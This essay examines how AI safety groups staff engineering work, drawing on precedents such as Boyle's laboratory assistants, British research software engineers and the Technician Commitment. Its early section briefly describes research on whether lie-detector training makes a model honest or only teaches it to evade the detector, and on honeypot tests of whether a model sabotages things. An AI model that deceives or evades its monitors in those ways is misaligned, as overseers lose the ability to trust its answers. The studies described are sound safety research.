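# Research software engineers and technicians in other sciences as precedents for staffing AI safety research

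## Who are a research group's technical staff, and which AI safety groups lack them?

Technical staff build, run or maintain the equipment, software or data that a laboratory or research group depends on, and are not expected to lead the research. Most experimental sciences have them, for example to maintain a chemistry department's spectrometers or a particle accelerator's magnets. A small AI safety group in a university may have none. Older sciences have tried several ways of providing such staff, including laboratory technicians, research software engineers in British universities, the large engineering departments of the physics laboratory CERN, and the mixed teams of the genome centres.

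A principal investigator (PI) is the researcher who leads a group and is responsible for its grants. A technician is a member of the technical staff whose main work is hands-on, such as operating, preparing, building or repairing things. A research software engineer (RSE) combines professional software engineering with an understanding of research, and usually works in a university or public laboratory. AI organisations usually use the title research engineer for someone who builds and runs machine-learning experiments and the tools for them. RSEs and research engineers may do similar work day to day, but they have different employers, and a research engineer's job can include a very large share of the research itself.

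### Why safety experiments need engineering

AI safety research studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is theoretical work that needs little engineering. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers two years of research by the safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. That research includes a proof that generally competent agents must have learned a model of their world.

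Much of the rest of Shah and Farquhar's list needs a lot of engineering. The team worked on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, as a defence against misuse of Google's Gemini models. Shah and Farquhar call the probes a complex change to make in production because they touch many parts of the infrastructure. The team also built honeypot evaluations, which put a model in a realistic situation where it could sabotage something and record whether it does, and tools that let researchers quickly see how a safety technique has changed a model's behaviour.

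The division of labour is easier to see in a smaller experiment. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2022, mentions in its job posting for an *Infrastructure Engineer* that it studies whether lie detectors make AI models honest or merely evasive. In a simplified version of such a study, the group might take a language model whose weights are public and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a modest set of chosen examples. During this training, a lie detector scores each answer, and the model loses reward whenever the detector flags a lie. The group then asks questions that the model has been shown to answer correctly, in situations where a false answer would earn it more, and counts the false answers. If the model gives fewer than before, the training may have taught it honesty. If it gives as many as before but the detector no longer flags them, the model has learned to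 evade the detector.

Four jobs go into this, and who does them depends on the group:

| Job | A group with technical staff | One PI and a few students |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The PI or a senior scientist | The PI, often with the student |
| Writing the training code | A research engineer, often with a scientist | The student |
| Keeping the cluster running | An infrastructure engineer | A university computing service, a cloud company or the student |
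| Maintaining the evaluation tool | A software engineer or RSE | The tool's outside developers, or whichever student used it last |

The training runs on the cluster, a set of networked machines with graphics processors (GPUs). The person who looks after the cluster is the closest thing to a technician in this experiment.

The routine task in the last row can change the result. Suppose the model gives 1,000 test answers, of which 300 are false, 500 are true and 200 are refusals. A tool that counts refusals as honest gives a deception rate of 30%, while one that leaves them out gives 37.5%. If the fine-tuned model refuses more often than the original, the first tool will show an improvement in honesty that may only reflect the extra refusals. Someone has to know how the tool counts refusals and notice when an update changes that.

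### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

Company laboratories are the best supplied with technical staff. In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised separate posts for research scientists and research engineers on its safety team, and planned to focus on engineers in the first round of hiring. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes a single role in their place, "member of technical staff", in which some people lean towards engineering and others towards science. Some openings still depend more on engineering skill, and researchers must also be fairly skilled engineers. Candidates may use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) in the engineering interviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a combined title. Its posting for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for people who could describe themselves as both engineers and scientists.

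A company safety team can also draw on engineers it did not hire. Shah and Farquhar report that Google's security teams worked with theirs to build monitoring into the AI agents that Google uses internally. MATS Research, which runs a training fellowship for safety researchers, found that the big companies treat safety research and putting it into production as distinct jobs, and that they fill the production jobs largely with existing engineers, who know the company's systems.

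Nonprofits vary more. METR, in Berkeley, tests what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has been hiring engineers specifically for its tools since at least early 2025, when its posting *DevOps Engineer* advertised a job running Vivaria, its own evaluation platform, with hundreds of containers (isolated environments in which programs, here tests, run) going at once. A year later METR (2026) wanted an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems. The tools had changed to Inspect, an open-source program, and Hawk, METR's own wrapper for it, and the scale had grown to many thousands of containers. The job resembles traditional technical staff jobs in other sciences, with duties that include managing user accounts and security rules and being the first person colleagues turn to when something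 breaks. Familiarity with AI safety is only a "nice to have".

METR's other technical posts are harder to classify. In the same month it merged its applications for research engineers and research scientists into one post, again called "Member of Technical Staff". It was hiring mainly for the group that runs its evaluations, where software engineering matters more than research science. By August 2026 a separate platform team supported that group, according to the posting for METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. METR's 2026 staff page lists 25 people under "Technical Staff" and seven under "Operations Staff". The technical heading covers people who design studies as well as people who build the software that studies run on, so the 25 are not all engineers.

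FAR.AI hired its technical staff in stages. When it advertised for its first *Head of Engineering* (2024), it had three research engineers and wanted six. By late 2025 it had more than 30 staff and a GPU cluster that some of its engineers had designed and built, but it was still looking for its first dedicated infrastructure hire. The duties listed for that job are probably ones the engineers had been fitting in around their other work: backups, access rights, security for sensitive data, advice on choosing a cloud supplier, and keeping the cluster up more than 95% of the time outside planned maintenance. The new hire would also have to be willing to be on call before major deadlines, for a few weeks each quarter. FAR.AI expected to double its research team within twelve to eighteen months, which must have made the old arrangement harder to keep up.

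In July 2026, FAR.AI's staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed 20 people under "Technical Staff", 17 of them simply as "Member of Technical Staff". One of the 17 specializes in computing clusters, and his own profile, *Matt Pallissard*, gives his job as infrastructure engineer. The shared title reflects a policy of overlapping roles. In its posting for a *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI describes a significant overlap between the scientist's role and the engineer's, promises engineers authorship on papers, and encourages them to propose research directions.

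At the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, the research engineer's role is even closer to a researcher's. Its *Research Engineer* posting, now closed, asks for a current PhD student or researcher, preferably with a paper at a leading machine-learning conference, who will be responsible for experiments from start to finish and write up the results. The last duty listed is supporting research infrastructure "as needed". A nonprofit can therefore employ several research engineers and still have no one whose main job is to maintain research infrastructure.

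A university group of one PI and a few students has no engineering posts, so there are no comparable job advertisements for it. Nobody seems to have counted how many safety groups are like this, so the right-hand column of the table describes a type of group rather than the field as a whole. Some academics appear to get engineering help through nonprofits. FAR.AI lists five professors and two PhD candidates as collaborators, at universities including MIT, Cornell and Columbia, though its staff page doesn't show who wrote the code. The Center for AI Safety expects its research engineers to work with academic partners and to use the center's cluster. FAR.AI also tells applicants that it can do research "at a scale surpassing academia", a recruiting claim that is believable when the comparison is with a group that has no cluster or engineer.

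### What the hiring surveys found

Several organisations have asked AI safety employers whom they struggle to hire, and engineers are not prominent in the answers. *Survey results* (2025), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports responses from 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who already know the subject. 80,000 Hours gives no counts, so we can't tell how far below these groups engineers would rank.

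MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Its main finding is that junior researchers are plentiful, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality drops, so employers pick people who need hardly any supervision. Technical employers currently prefer what MATS calls "iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, which is close to what a research engineer does. They also want people who can navigate a large shared codebase. However, they expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years.

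*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring, up to late April 2026. Its author expects technical research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, even though many of them accept fewer than 3% of applicants. These programmes aim to produce researchers and select for research skills. Senior researchers, research managers, experienced operations staff and grantmakers remain hard to hire. The field also needs information security specialists, whom very few programmes train. Of these roles, security specialists are the closest to technical staff. The review relies heavily on MATS for everything except grantmaking, as its author admits, so its agreement with MATS about senior researchers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

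The smaller sources also suggest a preference for experienced staff. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted people who could take responsibility for a piece of work without much help, and one of the four example profiles was an engineer who can make sound decisions about complex systems. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), whose compiler is unnamed, covers 69 open roles taken from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and 6% were within reach of someone early in a career. Only 11 roles specified a minimum number of years' experience, so the seniority figures are based mostly on the wording of job titles.

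However, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, expected more demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research. He was talking mainly about company safety teams, whose work is moving into production.

All of these sources can miss groups without engineers, because they measure posts that exist and are hard to fill. A PI whose grant never had room for an engineer has no vacancy to report, and wouldn't turn up in a survey of employers even if the group were losing months of work each year for lack of one. MATS chose its interviewees from funders, think tanks, companies, nonprofits and government bodies, and did not name university groups as a category. The three organisations that asked employers directly also train or advise job-seekers, and they mostly wanted to know what a candidate should learn. The older sciences have much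 more experience to offer on how a small group should divide its work.

### What makes a precedent informative

Nobody appears to have tested the older staffing arrangements in AI safety groups, so we can only infer which would work there. The strength of that inference depends equally on the type of work and the funding, and also on whether anyone knows how the arrangement turned out. Running a cluster resembles running any other shared instrument, but training code may change every week as the research question changes, so an arrangement that suits one could easily fail for the other. A PI on a three-year grant can't promise anyone a permanent job, and METR, which is funded mainly by donations, faces different risks from a laboratory with a guaranteed budget. A university that closed its central engineering team after five years is as useful a case as one that kept its team, provided that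 somebody wrote down why.

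## Why were technicians left out of accounts of science?

Laboratory technicians are the oldest of the four precedents, and for most of their history hardly anyone recorded what they did. In *The Invisible Technician*, the historian and sociologist Steven Shapin (1989) tried to explain why, using the laboratory of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist who did much to establish experiment as a way of settling questions about nature. Boyle's assistants did much of the work. Shapin argued that they are mostly missing from Boyle's books because they were paid servants.

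### Robert Boyle's assistants

Boyle was the son of an earl and could pay for his own research. He worked at home, first in Dorset, then in Oxford, and from 1668 in his sister's house in London, and his assistants were part of the household. We know a few of them because they later became prominent themselves. Robert Hooke built the air pump that Boyle used to begin his studies of air in the late 1650s. Denis Papin, a French physician, ran a later series of pump experiments, and Ambrose Godfrey made phosphorus for Boyle before going into business as a chemist. Boyle referred to many others only as a "laborant" or an "operator", or didn't mention them at all.

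Boyle's assistants tended the furnaces, distilled, weighed, worked the heavy pump and sealed its leaks. They noted down what happened, and took dictation because Boyle had poor eyesight. Boyle decided what to try and what the outcome meant, though this is only partly true of his work with Papin. Boyle published the book on those experiments under his own name, even though he acknowledged in print that Papin had carried them out with a pump of Papin's own design and written them up, and that a few of the inferences were more Papin's than his.

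Shapin's explanation starts from the fact that very few readers could repeat Boyle's experiments or come to watch them, so they had to take somebody's word for the results. People in Boyle's society trusted a gentleman's word most, because he had his own income, so nobody could order him to lie, and he would lose his reputation if he did. A servant depended on his master for a living and might say whatever his master wanted, so his testimony added nothing to his master's. Even if an assistant was the only person in the room when the mercury fell, other people accepted the reading as fact only when Boyle vouched for it.

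An experiment was also thought to belong to whoever paid for the work. John Locke, in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), thought it obvious that turf cut by his servant was his own property. By the same reasoning, Boyle could write "I" about a distillation that someone else had stayed up three nights to tend.

When Boyle mentioned his assistants, it was often because something had gone wrong. Shapin wrote that they "made machines work, but they could not make knowledge", in a passage that the online essay *modest witnesses* quotes via the philosopher Donna Haraway. He went on to list the exploded pumps, impure materials and badly ground glass that Boyle blamed on unnamed assistants. *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), a survey of later historical work, calls this point "a little mischievous", and Papin is certainly an exception to it. But it fits the rest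 of the argument, because Boyle could blame a failed trial on a clumsy servant without casting doubt on the method. Women had even less standing than male assistants. According to *modest witnesses*, their dependence ruled them out as witnesses altogether, although Boyle's London laboratory was in his sister's house.

### Three meanings of "invisible"

Boyle's assistants were absent from the record, had no authority over results, and had low status. Shapin uses the word "invisible" for all three, which is reasonable for a household where they nearly always went together. They need to be considered separately when staffing a research group, because they have different remedies. Adding technicians' names to a paper corrects the record. A technician has authority over results if her colleagues must deal with her objection to a dataset before they publish. Status depends mostly on pay, contracts,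 promotion and everyday courtesy.

Fossil preparators remove the rock from around fossils and repair the bones, and they learn how on the job. In *'Invisible technicians' in today's paleontology laboratories*, Caitlin Wylie (2013) found that publications rarely describe preparators or their work, and that even laboratory records often leave them out. Yet preparators use diverse techniques, and every later study of a specimen depends on the choices they made.

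Low status can be a problem even for people who are fully credited in the published record. *Not "Mere Technicians"*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, a magazine for biologists, mentions a postdoctoral researcher who complained of feeling like "a glorified technician" and then took back the "glorified". Postdocs are named as authors on papers, so the complaint can only have been about rank. An editor cut the remark from the piece where it was originally due to appear. The writer had the impression, which he admits is only an impression, that younger scientists often talk this way.

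### What technicians know

Sociologists began to observe technicians at work in the same period. Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky, in *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), studied technicians in university biology laboratories. They describe technicians as working between the physical world of cells, reagents and machines and the symbolic world of numbers, images and charts that scientists reason about. Technicians turn the first into the second, and look after the materials and machines needed to keep doing this.

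Running a flow cytometer, a common instrument in biology, is an example of a technician's work. The machine sends cells one at a time past a laser, and detectors record the light each cell scatters or emits. The scientist receives a chart meant to show one dot per cell. Some dots may represent dead cells, clumps of two or three cells, or debris, and a partly blocked nozzle can shift the whole pattern. The technician who prepared the sample and heard the pump straining has a good idea which dots to distrust. A scientist who sees only the chart may mistake the shift for a biological effect.

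Barley and Bechky found that technicians had a great deal of this knowledge, which the scientists often lacked. It was tied to particular materials and machines, came from long practice, and was hard to write down. The scientists relied on it every day but ranked the people who had it below those with formal theoretical training. A student in an AI safety group who happens to know how the evaluation tool counts refusals has similar knowledge.

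Park Doing's work is more directly about authority. He had been an operator at Cornell University's synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and he made it the subject of his study. Operators at such facilities are visible. SLAC (2019), a US national laboratory with a similar X-ray source, published a profile of one of its six duty operators, who keep 32 experimental stations supplied with X-rays and put the visiting scientists first. Another SLAC staff profile that year described the lab's accelerator operators as among the people who know the physical machine best.

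In *"Lab Hands" and the "Scarlet O"* (2004; the O is for operator), Doing described operators at Cornell who claimed a feel for the equipment that came from years of handling it. The scientists accepted that the operators had skill, but tended to assume that a scientist could learn what an operator knew by spending enough time on the floor, while an operator couldn't learn the physics in the same way. If everyone accepts that assumption, the scientist has the last word on what has gone wrong, even when the operator has the better evidence. Doing concluded that arguments about who understood the machine were also arguments about who controlled the work. His own years as an operator gave him access that few ethnographers get, and perhaps some sympathy for the operators.

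### Does a seventeenth-century household explain a modern laboratory?

Shapin's explanation applies only in part to modern science. It depends on a contrast between gentlemen with private incomes and servants who needed wages, but scientists now earn wages too, and nobody thinks a salary makes a principal investigator's testimony worthless. Technicians now have employment contracts and often degrees, so if they are still missing from accounts of science, there must be another reason.

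Boyle's house may not have been typical of its own time either. Ursula Klein found in *The Laboratory Challenge* that before the nineteenth century, the word "laboratory" nearly always meant a place for chemical operations such as distillation. Such places were artisans' workplaces as well as scientific ones. An artisan in his own workshop answered for his own products, so in an apothecary's laboratory the person doing the distilling might well have been the person in charge.

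In Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's explanation, which doesn't depend on class, a paper persuades readers partly by leaving out how its facts were made, so technicians' work is omitted along with failed runs and broken glassware. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), their study of a biology laboratory in California, they followed results from the bench to the published paper. Once a data sheet reaches the office, they wrote in a passage quoted in the online essay *a paradox*, "one can forget the several weeks of work by technicians" behind it, along with what it cost.

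This explains why papers leave out the work better than it explains why they leave out the worker. A doctoral student's weeks at the bench are left out of the paper too, but the student's name still goes at the top. Nor does it explain Wylie's finding about laboratory records, which have no outside reader to persuade. A staff article from the University of Leeds, *A scientist, an artist, and a technician walk into a bar*, complains that an experiment counts as research when an academic scientist does it, while a technician who does the same experiment faces an "acknowledgement gap". That is closer to Shapin's point, since the technician's job category has the effect that the rank of servant had in Boyle's house.

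The pattern has appeared in too many other places to depend on the peculiarities of Boyle's household. Historians have described it among the people who scanned film for particle physicists, and bioinformaticians in genome centres have complained of it. Irene Pasquetto and a co-author, drawing on fifteen years of research, traced several kinds of invisible labour in data-intensive science.

Some historians think this literature has paid too little attention to conflict. In a discussion in the Labor and Working-Class History Association's *Issues of Labor* (2024), the historians of science Roberts and Hui observed that their colleagues had written a lot about hidden labour but very little about labour disputes or class formation. The criticism matters for remedies. Publicity should help if technicians have poor contracts because nobody notices them, but it may change little if the reason is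 that they are cheap and easy to replace when a grant ends. Boyle's assistants belonged to a household that could afford them, but in 2025 an experienced technical worker in the brain sciences commented on Harvard's page for Shapin's article that their job had just ended for lack of funds.

### What it costs the science

Boyle's results became famous while most of his assistants stayed anonymous, so good science is possible without crediting technicians. It is easier to show that anonymity harms the technicians than that it harms the research. A technician whose name is on none of her work will have trouble showing the next employer what she can do.

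The best historical evidence that leaving technicians out harmed science concerns replication. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Shapin and Simon Schaffer traced the attempts to build air pumps in the 1660s. Boyle wrote unusually long and detailed descriptions, but only people who had seen an existing pump seem to have got one working. The pump depended partly on the skill of those who built and operated it, which Boyle's descriptions didn't capture. A better account of what Hooke did might have helped, though some of it may have been impossible to write down. Naming him on the title page wouldn't have made the pump easier to replicate.

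Inside a laboratory, technicians' lack of authority is a greater danger than their lack of credit. A PI who listens to a technician can leave her out of the paper without harming the science, but one who ignores her can mistake the effect of a blocked nozzle for a discovery and publish it. *Managing Laboratory Work Through Skepticism*, Jason Owen-Smith's ethnography of a neuroscience laboratory, describes how members use scepticism to control and evaluate one another's work, and connects this to status. If doubts count for less when they come from lower-status members, the errors most likely to survive are those that only a technician is in a position to notice.

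There is little direct evidence that this happens. In The Scientist's *Technicians Strike Back*, a technician who wrote to the magazine described having "seen bad science that I couldn't fix", and also having saved other people from a lot of embarrassment and a large research project from failure. This is one person's account of their own importance, but it is also what one would expect to hear from someone with knowledge and no authority. Measuring the effect would require comparing error rates between laboratories where technicians can block a result and laboratories where they can't, which would be hard to arrange.

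### When staff prefer not to be seen

Some technicians find invisibility useful. Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. We see work through indicators, such as sweat, a finished object or a completed form, and people negotiate over which indicators count. As the podcast Talking About Organizations summarises it, other people sometimes see the product but not the worker, sometimes the worker but not the work, and sometimes neither. For example, an employer may notice a clean room but not the cleaner, while patients and doctors see nurses all day without registering much of what they do.

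The nurses' case shows that visibility can have drawbacks. In the 1990s a group in Iowa drew up a standard classification of nursing tasks, partly so that hospitals would recognise and pay for work they had overlooked. But a list detailed enough to prove that nurses do a task also lets a manager time it, or give it to someone who will do it for less money. Star and Strauss argued that visibility can bring both legitimacy and surveillance, and usually more paperwork. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue in which their article appeared, likewise calls visibility neither good nor bad in itself. It distinguishes four kinds of invisible work, which Ghostweather's *Invisible Work, a Short Essay* (2005) reproduces. Most laboratory technicians probably belong in the same category as telephone operators, whose work others classed as routine although it required considerable knowledge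 and problem-solving.

In a later essay, Wylie discusses how technicians such as her fossil preparators use some forms of invisibility to keep power and autonomy in the laboratory, according to Bangham and Kaplan's introduction to it in *Invisibility and Labour in the Human Sciences* (2016). That seems plausible, since a scientist who doesn't know how a preparator removes rock can hardly tell the preparator to do it differently. Bangham and Kaplan also report that one commentator, Minakshi Menon, had worked with translators who wanted to stay invisible, and thought scholars should sometimes respect such a wish.

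Technicians benefit from the autonomy of keeping their methods private, but nobody else can check undocumented methods, and the group loses them when the technician leaves. Most technicians who prefer this privacy would presumably still like a permanent contract and their name in the acknowledgements, so their preference shouldn't be an excuse to deny them either.

### The Technician Commitment

The largest organised attempt at a remedy is Britain's Technician Commitment, launched in May 2017 by the Science Council, which oversees professional registration for scientists and technicians, with support from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation. Universities and research institutes that sign it promise to improve conditions for their technical staff. Times Higher Education counted 36 signatories at the launch, including a quarter of UK universities. Within a year about half of the country's universities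 and research institutes had joined, according to the Gatsby Foundation's *Technician Commitment one year in*, which also warns that Britain may need as many as 700,000 more technicians within a decade. That estimate covers all of industry and is little guide to the need in university laboratories.

Signing commits an institution to a cycle of plans and reports. Imperial College London, whose current plan runs from January 2025 to December 2027, defines the four themes. Visibility means people can identify the institution's technicians and see what they contribute. Recognition comes through professional registration and awards. Career development requires clear, documented routes to promotion, and sustainability means securing the supply of technical skills and making full use of them. Visibility concerns the record of technicians' work, while recognition and career development mostly concern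 their status. None of the four themes gives technicians a say in whether a result is sound, unless "full use" is read very broadly.

Some universities have made changes. Lancaster University's *Technician Commitment* page lists career grades, which are posts that span two pay grades and come with an agreed plan for moving from the lower to the higher. The university's science and technology faculty set aside a training budget for technicians, and a two-year project mapped the skills expected at each stage of a technical career. Technicians at Lancaster can now find out what promotion requires, which is an improvement on having no route to promotion.

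Evidence on the scheme as a whole is weaker and comes largely from people with a stake in it. After the first year Lord Sainsbury, who set up the Gatsby Foundation, said that progress had "exceeded all expectations" and that most early signatories had already made significant changes, according to the university alliance GW4. The University of Essex's *How we are renewing our pledge to the Technician Commitment* (2025) reports more than 140 signatories and continuing difficulty across the sector in recruiting technical staff. It also notes that the Commitment had appointed two staff of its own on fixed-term contracts. The Technician Commitment now claims more than 150 organisations, including supporters as well as signatories. Its ninth-anniversary statement lists new networks, stronger action plans, a higher profile for technical roles and eight years of sponsoring a national award for technicians.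 These are mostly activities, which a university could carry out without retaining more of its technicians.

*Synergies and Gaps in Support for Technical Career Development*, a preprint by Samuel Jackson (2026), is the most independent study of the results. Jackson used a computer to analyze the text of signatories' action plans and progress reports. He found that institutions rarely cited resources from professional bodies, which suggests that they were not using help already available. He called for more prescriptive national guidance and proposed a standard portfolio that technicians could use to prove their skills to an employer. Because he relied on what universities wrote about themselves, his data can show gaps in the plans but not whether anyone's job improved.

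From 2027 the Technician Commitment will change how signatories assess themselves and introduce a "maturity framework" with markers of progress, according to its *Evaluating Impact*. A stronger test would compare technicians' pay, turnover and authorship at universities that signed in 2017 with those at universities that signed several years later.

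## How did UK universities create the job of research software engineer?

Technicians had low status, but universities had a job category for them. In 2012 most British universities had no such category for people who wrote research software. A PI who needed one usually hired a postdoctoral researcher, in a post designed for someone building a publication record. The postdoc spent the day writing code, which left little time to write the papers on which promotion depended.

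Louise Brown had worked as a software engineer for 25 years and had a doctorate in mechanical engineering. While employed as a research fellow, she developed TexGen, a program that models the geometry of textiles. Her university refused to promote her because she had too few publications, according to *Research Software Engineers* (Brett, Croucher and colleagues, 2017), a report on the state of the profession by seven of the people who helped establish it.

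Grant rules made things worse because a university could recover overheads on a researcher but not on a software specialist, so it earned more if the application called the programmer a researcher. Reviewers, who were researchers themselves, also preferred to see researchers on a grant. Baxter, Chue Hong and colleagues (2012), in *The Research Software Engineer*, complained that the research councils had no policy for funding software, so applicants had to disguise it. When a project ended, its developer moved to another one, leaving nobody who knew the code.

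Baxter and colleagues wrote up a discussion from a March 2012 workshop at Queen's College, Oxford. The workshop was run by the Software Sustainability Institute, which campaigns for better research software. James Hetherington of University College London (UCL) led the discussion, and he and the seven other participants wanted to know why academia had no career for software developers.

### A name for the job

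The first step was to choose a name for the developers. Simon Hettrick, then deputy director of the Software Sustainability Institute, describes the choice in *A not-so-brief history of Research Software Engineers* (2016). The name had to be short, descriptive, and acceptable to both the developers and university administrators. "Research software engineer" names the two skills the job combines, research and software engineering.

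In 2014 the institute examined 10,000 academic job adverts and found about 400 for software development, with almost 200 different titles. OpenDreamKit (2018), a European project on mathematical software, gives the number of titles as 194 but dates the study to before 2012. Hettrick, who gives the 2014 date, worked at the institute and is more likely to be right. If he is, the study came too late to have prompted the choice of name, although people often cite it as the reason.

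There were practical reasons to start with a name. An employer could not easily advertise a job that had 200 titles, and a developer could not easily search for one. *I don't fix printers or do IT support* (Law, 2014) reports that Ashley Towers almost didn't apply for a job he came to love at the University of Sheffield because the title was wrong. Hettrick was shocked by how many developers thought they were the only person in academia doing this work, and people who believe that are unlikely to organise. Developers could also adopt a name without spending money or asking anyone's permission. After returning home from Oxford, Robert Haines, a developer at the University of Manchester, ignored his official title and began calling himself a research software engineer.

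Baxter and colleagues published their position paper later in 2012. They distinguished the RSE from the "researcher-developer", who writes a lot of code but wants to be judged on scientific results. They estimated that training an RSE takes at least a decade, because it combines a doctorate and postdoctoral work with an equally demanding education in software. They asked universities and funders to recognise the role in grants and promotions. They also wanted every researcher to learn the basics of software engineering, and software to count fully in the national assessment of university research.

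### From a workshop to a professional society

In January 2013 the institute set up a policy team under Hettrick and made RSEs its first campaign. The team got articles into the higher-education press and raised the subject at every conference it could. That September, 56 people who already called themselves RSEs came to a first workshop, again in Oxford, and voted unanimously to form an association.

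Accounts differ on when the association began. The Society of Research Software Engineering's *History* gives 2013, while Brett and colleagues give January 2014. Both dates are defensible, since the vote was in September 2013 and the launch was in January 2014. Hettrick remembers the association starting the week after the workshop, which doesn't fit this timeline. The association gained 50 members in its first week and had 780 by February 2017.

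The campaigners also lobbied the research councils, as Third Bit's *What is a Research Software Engineer?* recounts. In 2015 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) announced fellowships for RSEs. Each would pay for a fellow and one member of staff for five years, which was enough to start a small group. There were 211 applicants for three places, and EPSRC found more money and awarded seven.

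Louise Brown, one of the seven, was promoted soon afterwards. A major funder had now shown that it valued work like hers on TexGen, though the program itself was the same as before. Mike Croucher, another fellow, found that academics became keener to include his team in their grants and that his university took more interest in giving RSEs a career structure. According to Brett and colleagues, several institutions began to set up structures that suited RSEs, to accommodate future rounds of fellowships. The sums were small for a research council, but they seem to have influenced even universities that had no fellow.

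New fellows helped found RSE groups at Sheffield and Bristol. These groups followed the model UCL had introduced in 2012, in which a central team of engineers works for many research groups. EPSRC also paid for the community's first permanent employee and provided seed money for a conference. The conference drew 202 people from 14 countries in September 2016, and some of the German attendees later founded their own association. The British association became a charity, the Society of Research Software Engineering, in March 2019, which allowed it to hold funds and employ staff.

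### What the sceptics argued

Hettrick recalls near-universal support for the campaign, but a few people objected, some because they thought academia had managed perfectly well for centuries without RSEs. He doesn't reply to this directly. Academia had no software for most of that time, but the institute had surveyed researchers at 15 leading universities and found that 92% used research software and two-thirds called it fundamental to their work.

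That only shows that researchers need software, and 56% of those surveyed were already writing their own. Better evidence that they needed specialists came from the institute's first national survey of RSEs, in January 2016, which had 335 responses from the UK. About 45% of respondents said their most important project would fail if it lost one developer, and 78% had no written plan for handing the software to somebody new. The institute sent the survey to members of the association, so these answers may not be typical of everyone who wrote research code. Still, a project that depends on one person is clearly at risk when that person has a short contract and no prospect of promotion.

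Other critics regarded software developers as mere technicians. Hettrick called this snobbery towards both technicians and developers. But the campaigners also distinguished RSEs from technicians. The 2012 position paper said that an RSE's work "cannot be simplified to that of a technician". In 2017, Brett and colleagues argued against employing RSEs on technicians' career paths, because technicians earned even less and universities try to keep pay consistent within a path. They also thought that the label "technician", however unfairly, didn't suggest someone who helps to shape the research.

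This was a reasonable position on pay, since most RSEs earned £30,000 to £34,000 while the average software developer in British industry earned £53,000. But it meant the campaign sought a better category for its own members and left the technicians' category as it was. Brett and colleagues also rejected the usual IT career path, because most universities had centralised IT and a research group couldn't recruit into it. Manchester and UCL were exceptions, with specialist paths for research IT.

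The last objection was that the problem was too big, because solving it would require changes by researchers, funders and dozens of universities, each with its own finance and personnel departments. Hettrick answered that a partial improvement was still worth having. People also asked him whether universities should train developers for industry rather than try to keep them. He accepted that they should train developers for industry, but saw no reason why they couldn't keep some, especially those who wanted a research career. He also thought that people who moved between universities and industry would benefit both.

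### Jobs and careers by 2026

The clearest sign of growth is the number of RSE groups, which rose from one in 2012, at UCL, to 20 across the country by 2017. The Software Sustainability Institute counted about 40 in a midterm review written around the end of 2022.

Estimates of the number of people are much rougher. In 2017 Brett and colleagues estimated that the UK had between 1,000 and 14,000 RSEs. The lower figure came from the association's membership, and the upper one from the 4–7% of academic job adverts that asked for software development skills. The institute's review gave a worldwide total of around 10,000 and a growth rate of 75% a year for RSE posts. That rate can't have lasted long, because 1,000 British posts in 2017 would have grown to more than 16,000 by 2022, well above the review's worldwide total.

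The national survey has since become international. The 2026 edition drew more than 950 responses from 55 countries, and detailed analyses are planned over the next year (Donnay, 2026, *RSE Survey Data Release*). Anyone who writes software for research can answer, whatever their title, so the results describe the respondents and can't be used to work out how many RSEs there are.

Contracts have improved for some RSEs. Many of the central groups hired them permanently, although some of these posts depended on continued grant income. An RSE still employed as a postdoc has much worse prospects. Vitae's *CEDARS 2025 Policy Brief* (2025) reports that 64% of research-only staff had fixed-term contracts and another 13% had contracts that depended on funding, though these figures cover researchers in general, not RSEs in particular. In Barclay's *Early Career Perspectives on Career and Skills in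 Research Software* (2025), Ryan Field, an RSE at the University of Glasgow, says he might have left for industry if he hadn't had a permanent contract.

Promotion has probably changed least. Another of Barclay's four interviewees, Piper Fowler-Wright, works at the Rosalind Franklin Institute, which has five career tiers and mentions RSEs in two of them. The promotion criteria are still mainly publications, teaching and grants, but he feels well supported because his team leaders are RSEs. Andrew McNaughton described clearer career paths at the Met Office, the national weather service, though as part of the Civil Service it offered limited progression. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but Fowler-Wright's complaint about promotion criteria is almost the same as Brown's.

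Employers don't seem to agree on what the job requires, either. STEP-UP's *Recruiting digital research technical professionals* (2025) looked at job descriptions for RSEs and similar staff, and found that employers mostly either expected a doctorate or equivalent experience, or asked for an undergraduate degree at most. Those who expect a doctorate may want people who understand how research works, for which a doctorate is a convenient but expensive proxy.

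### Software in research assessment

Every few years the Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades the research that British universities submit, and the grades help determine how much public money each university receives. Universities could submit software to the 2014 exercise, but only 38 of about 191,000 outputs were software, as Hettrick pointed out in *Year-long competition will highlight the research staff that publications overlook*. He blamed the university committees that chose the submissions rather than the REF's rules. The committees were under great pressure to get high scores and knew how panels treated papers, so submitting anything else looked risky.

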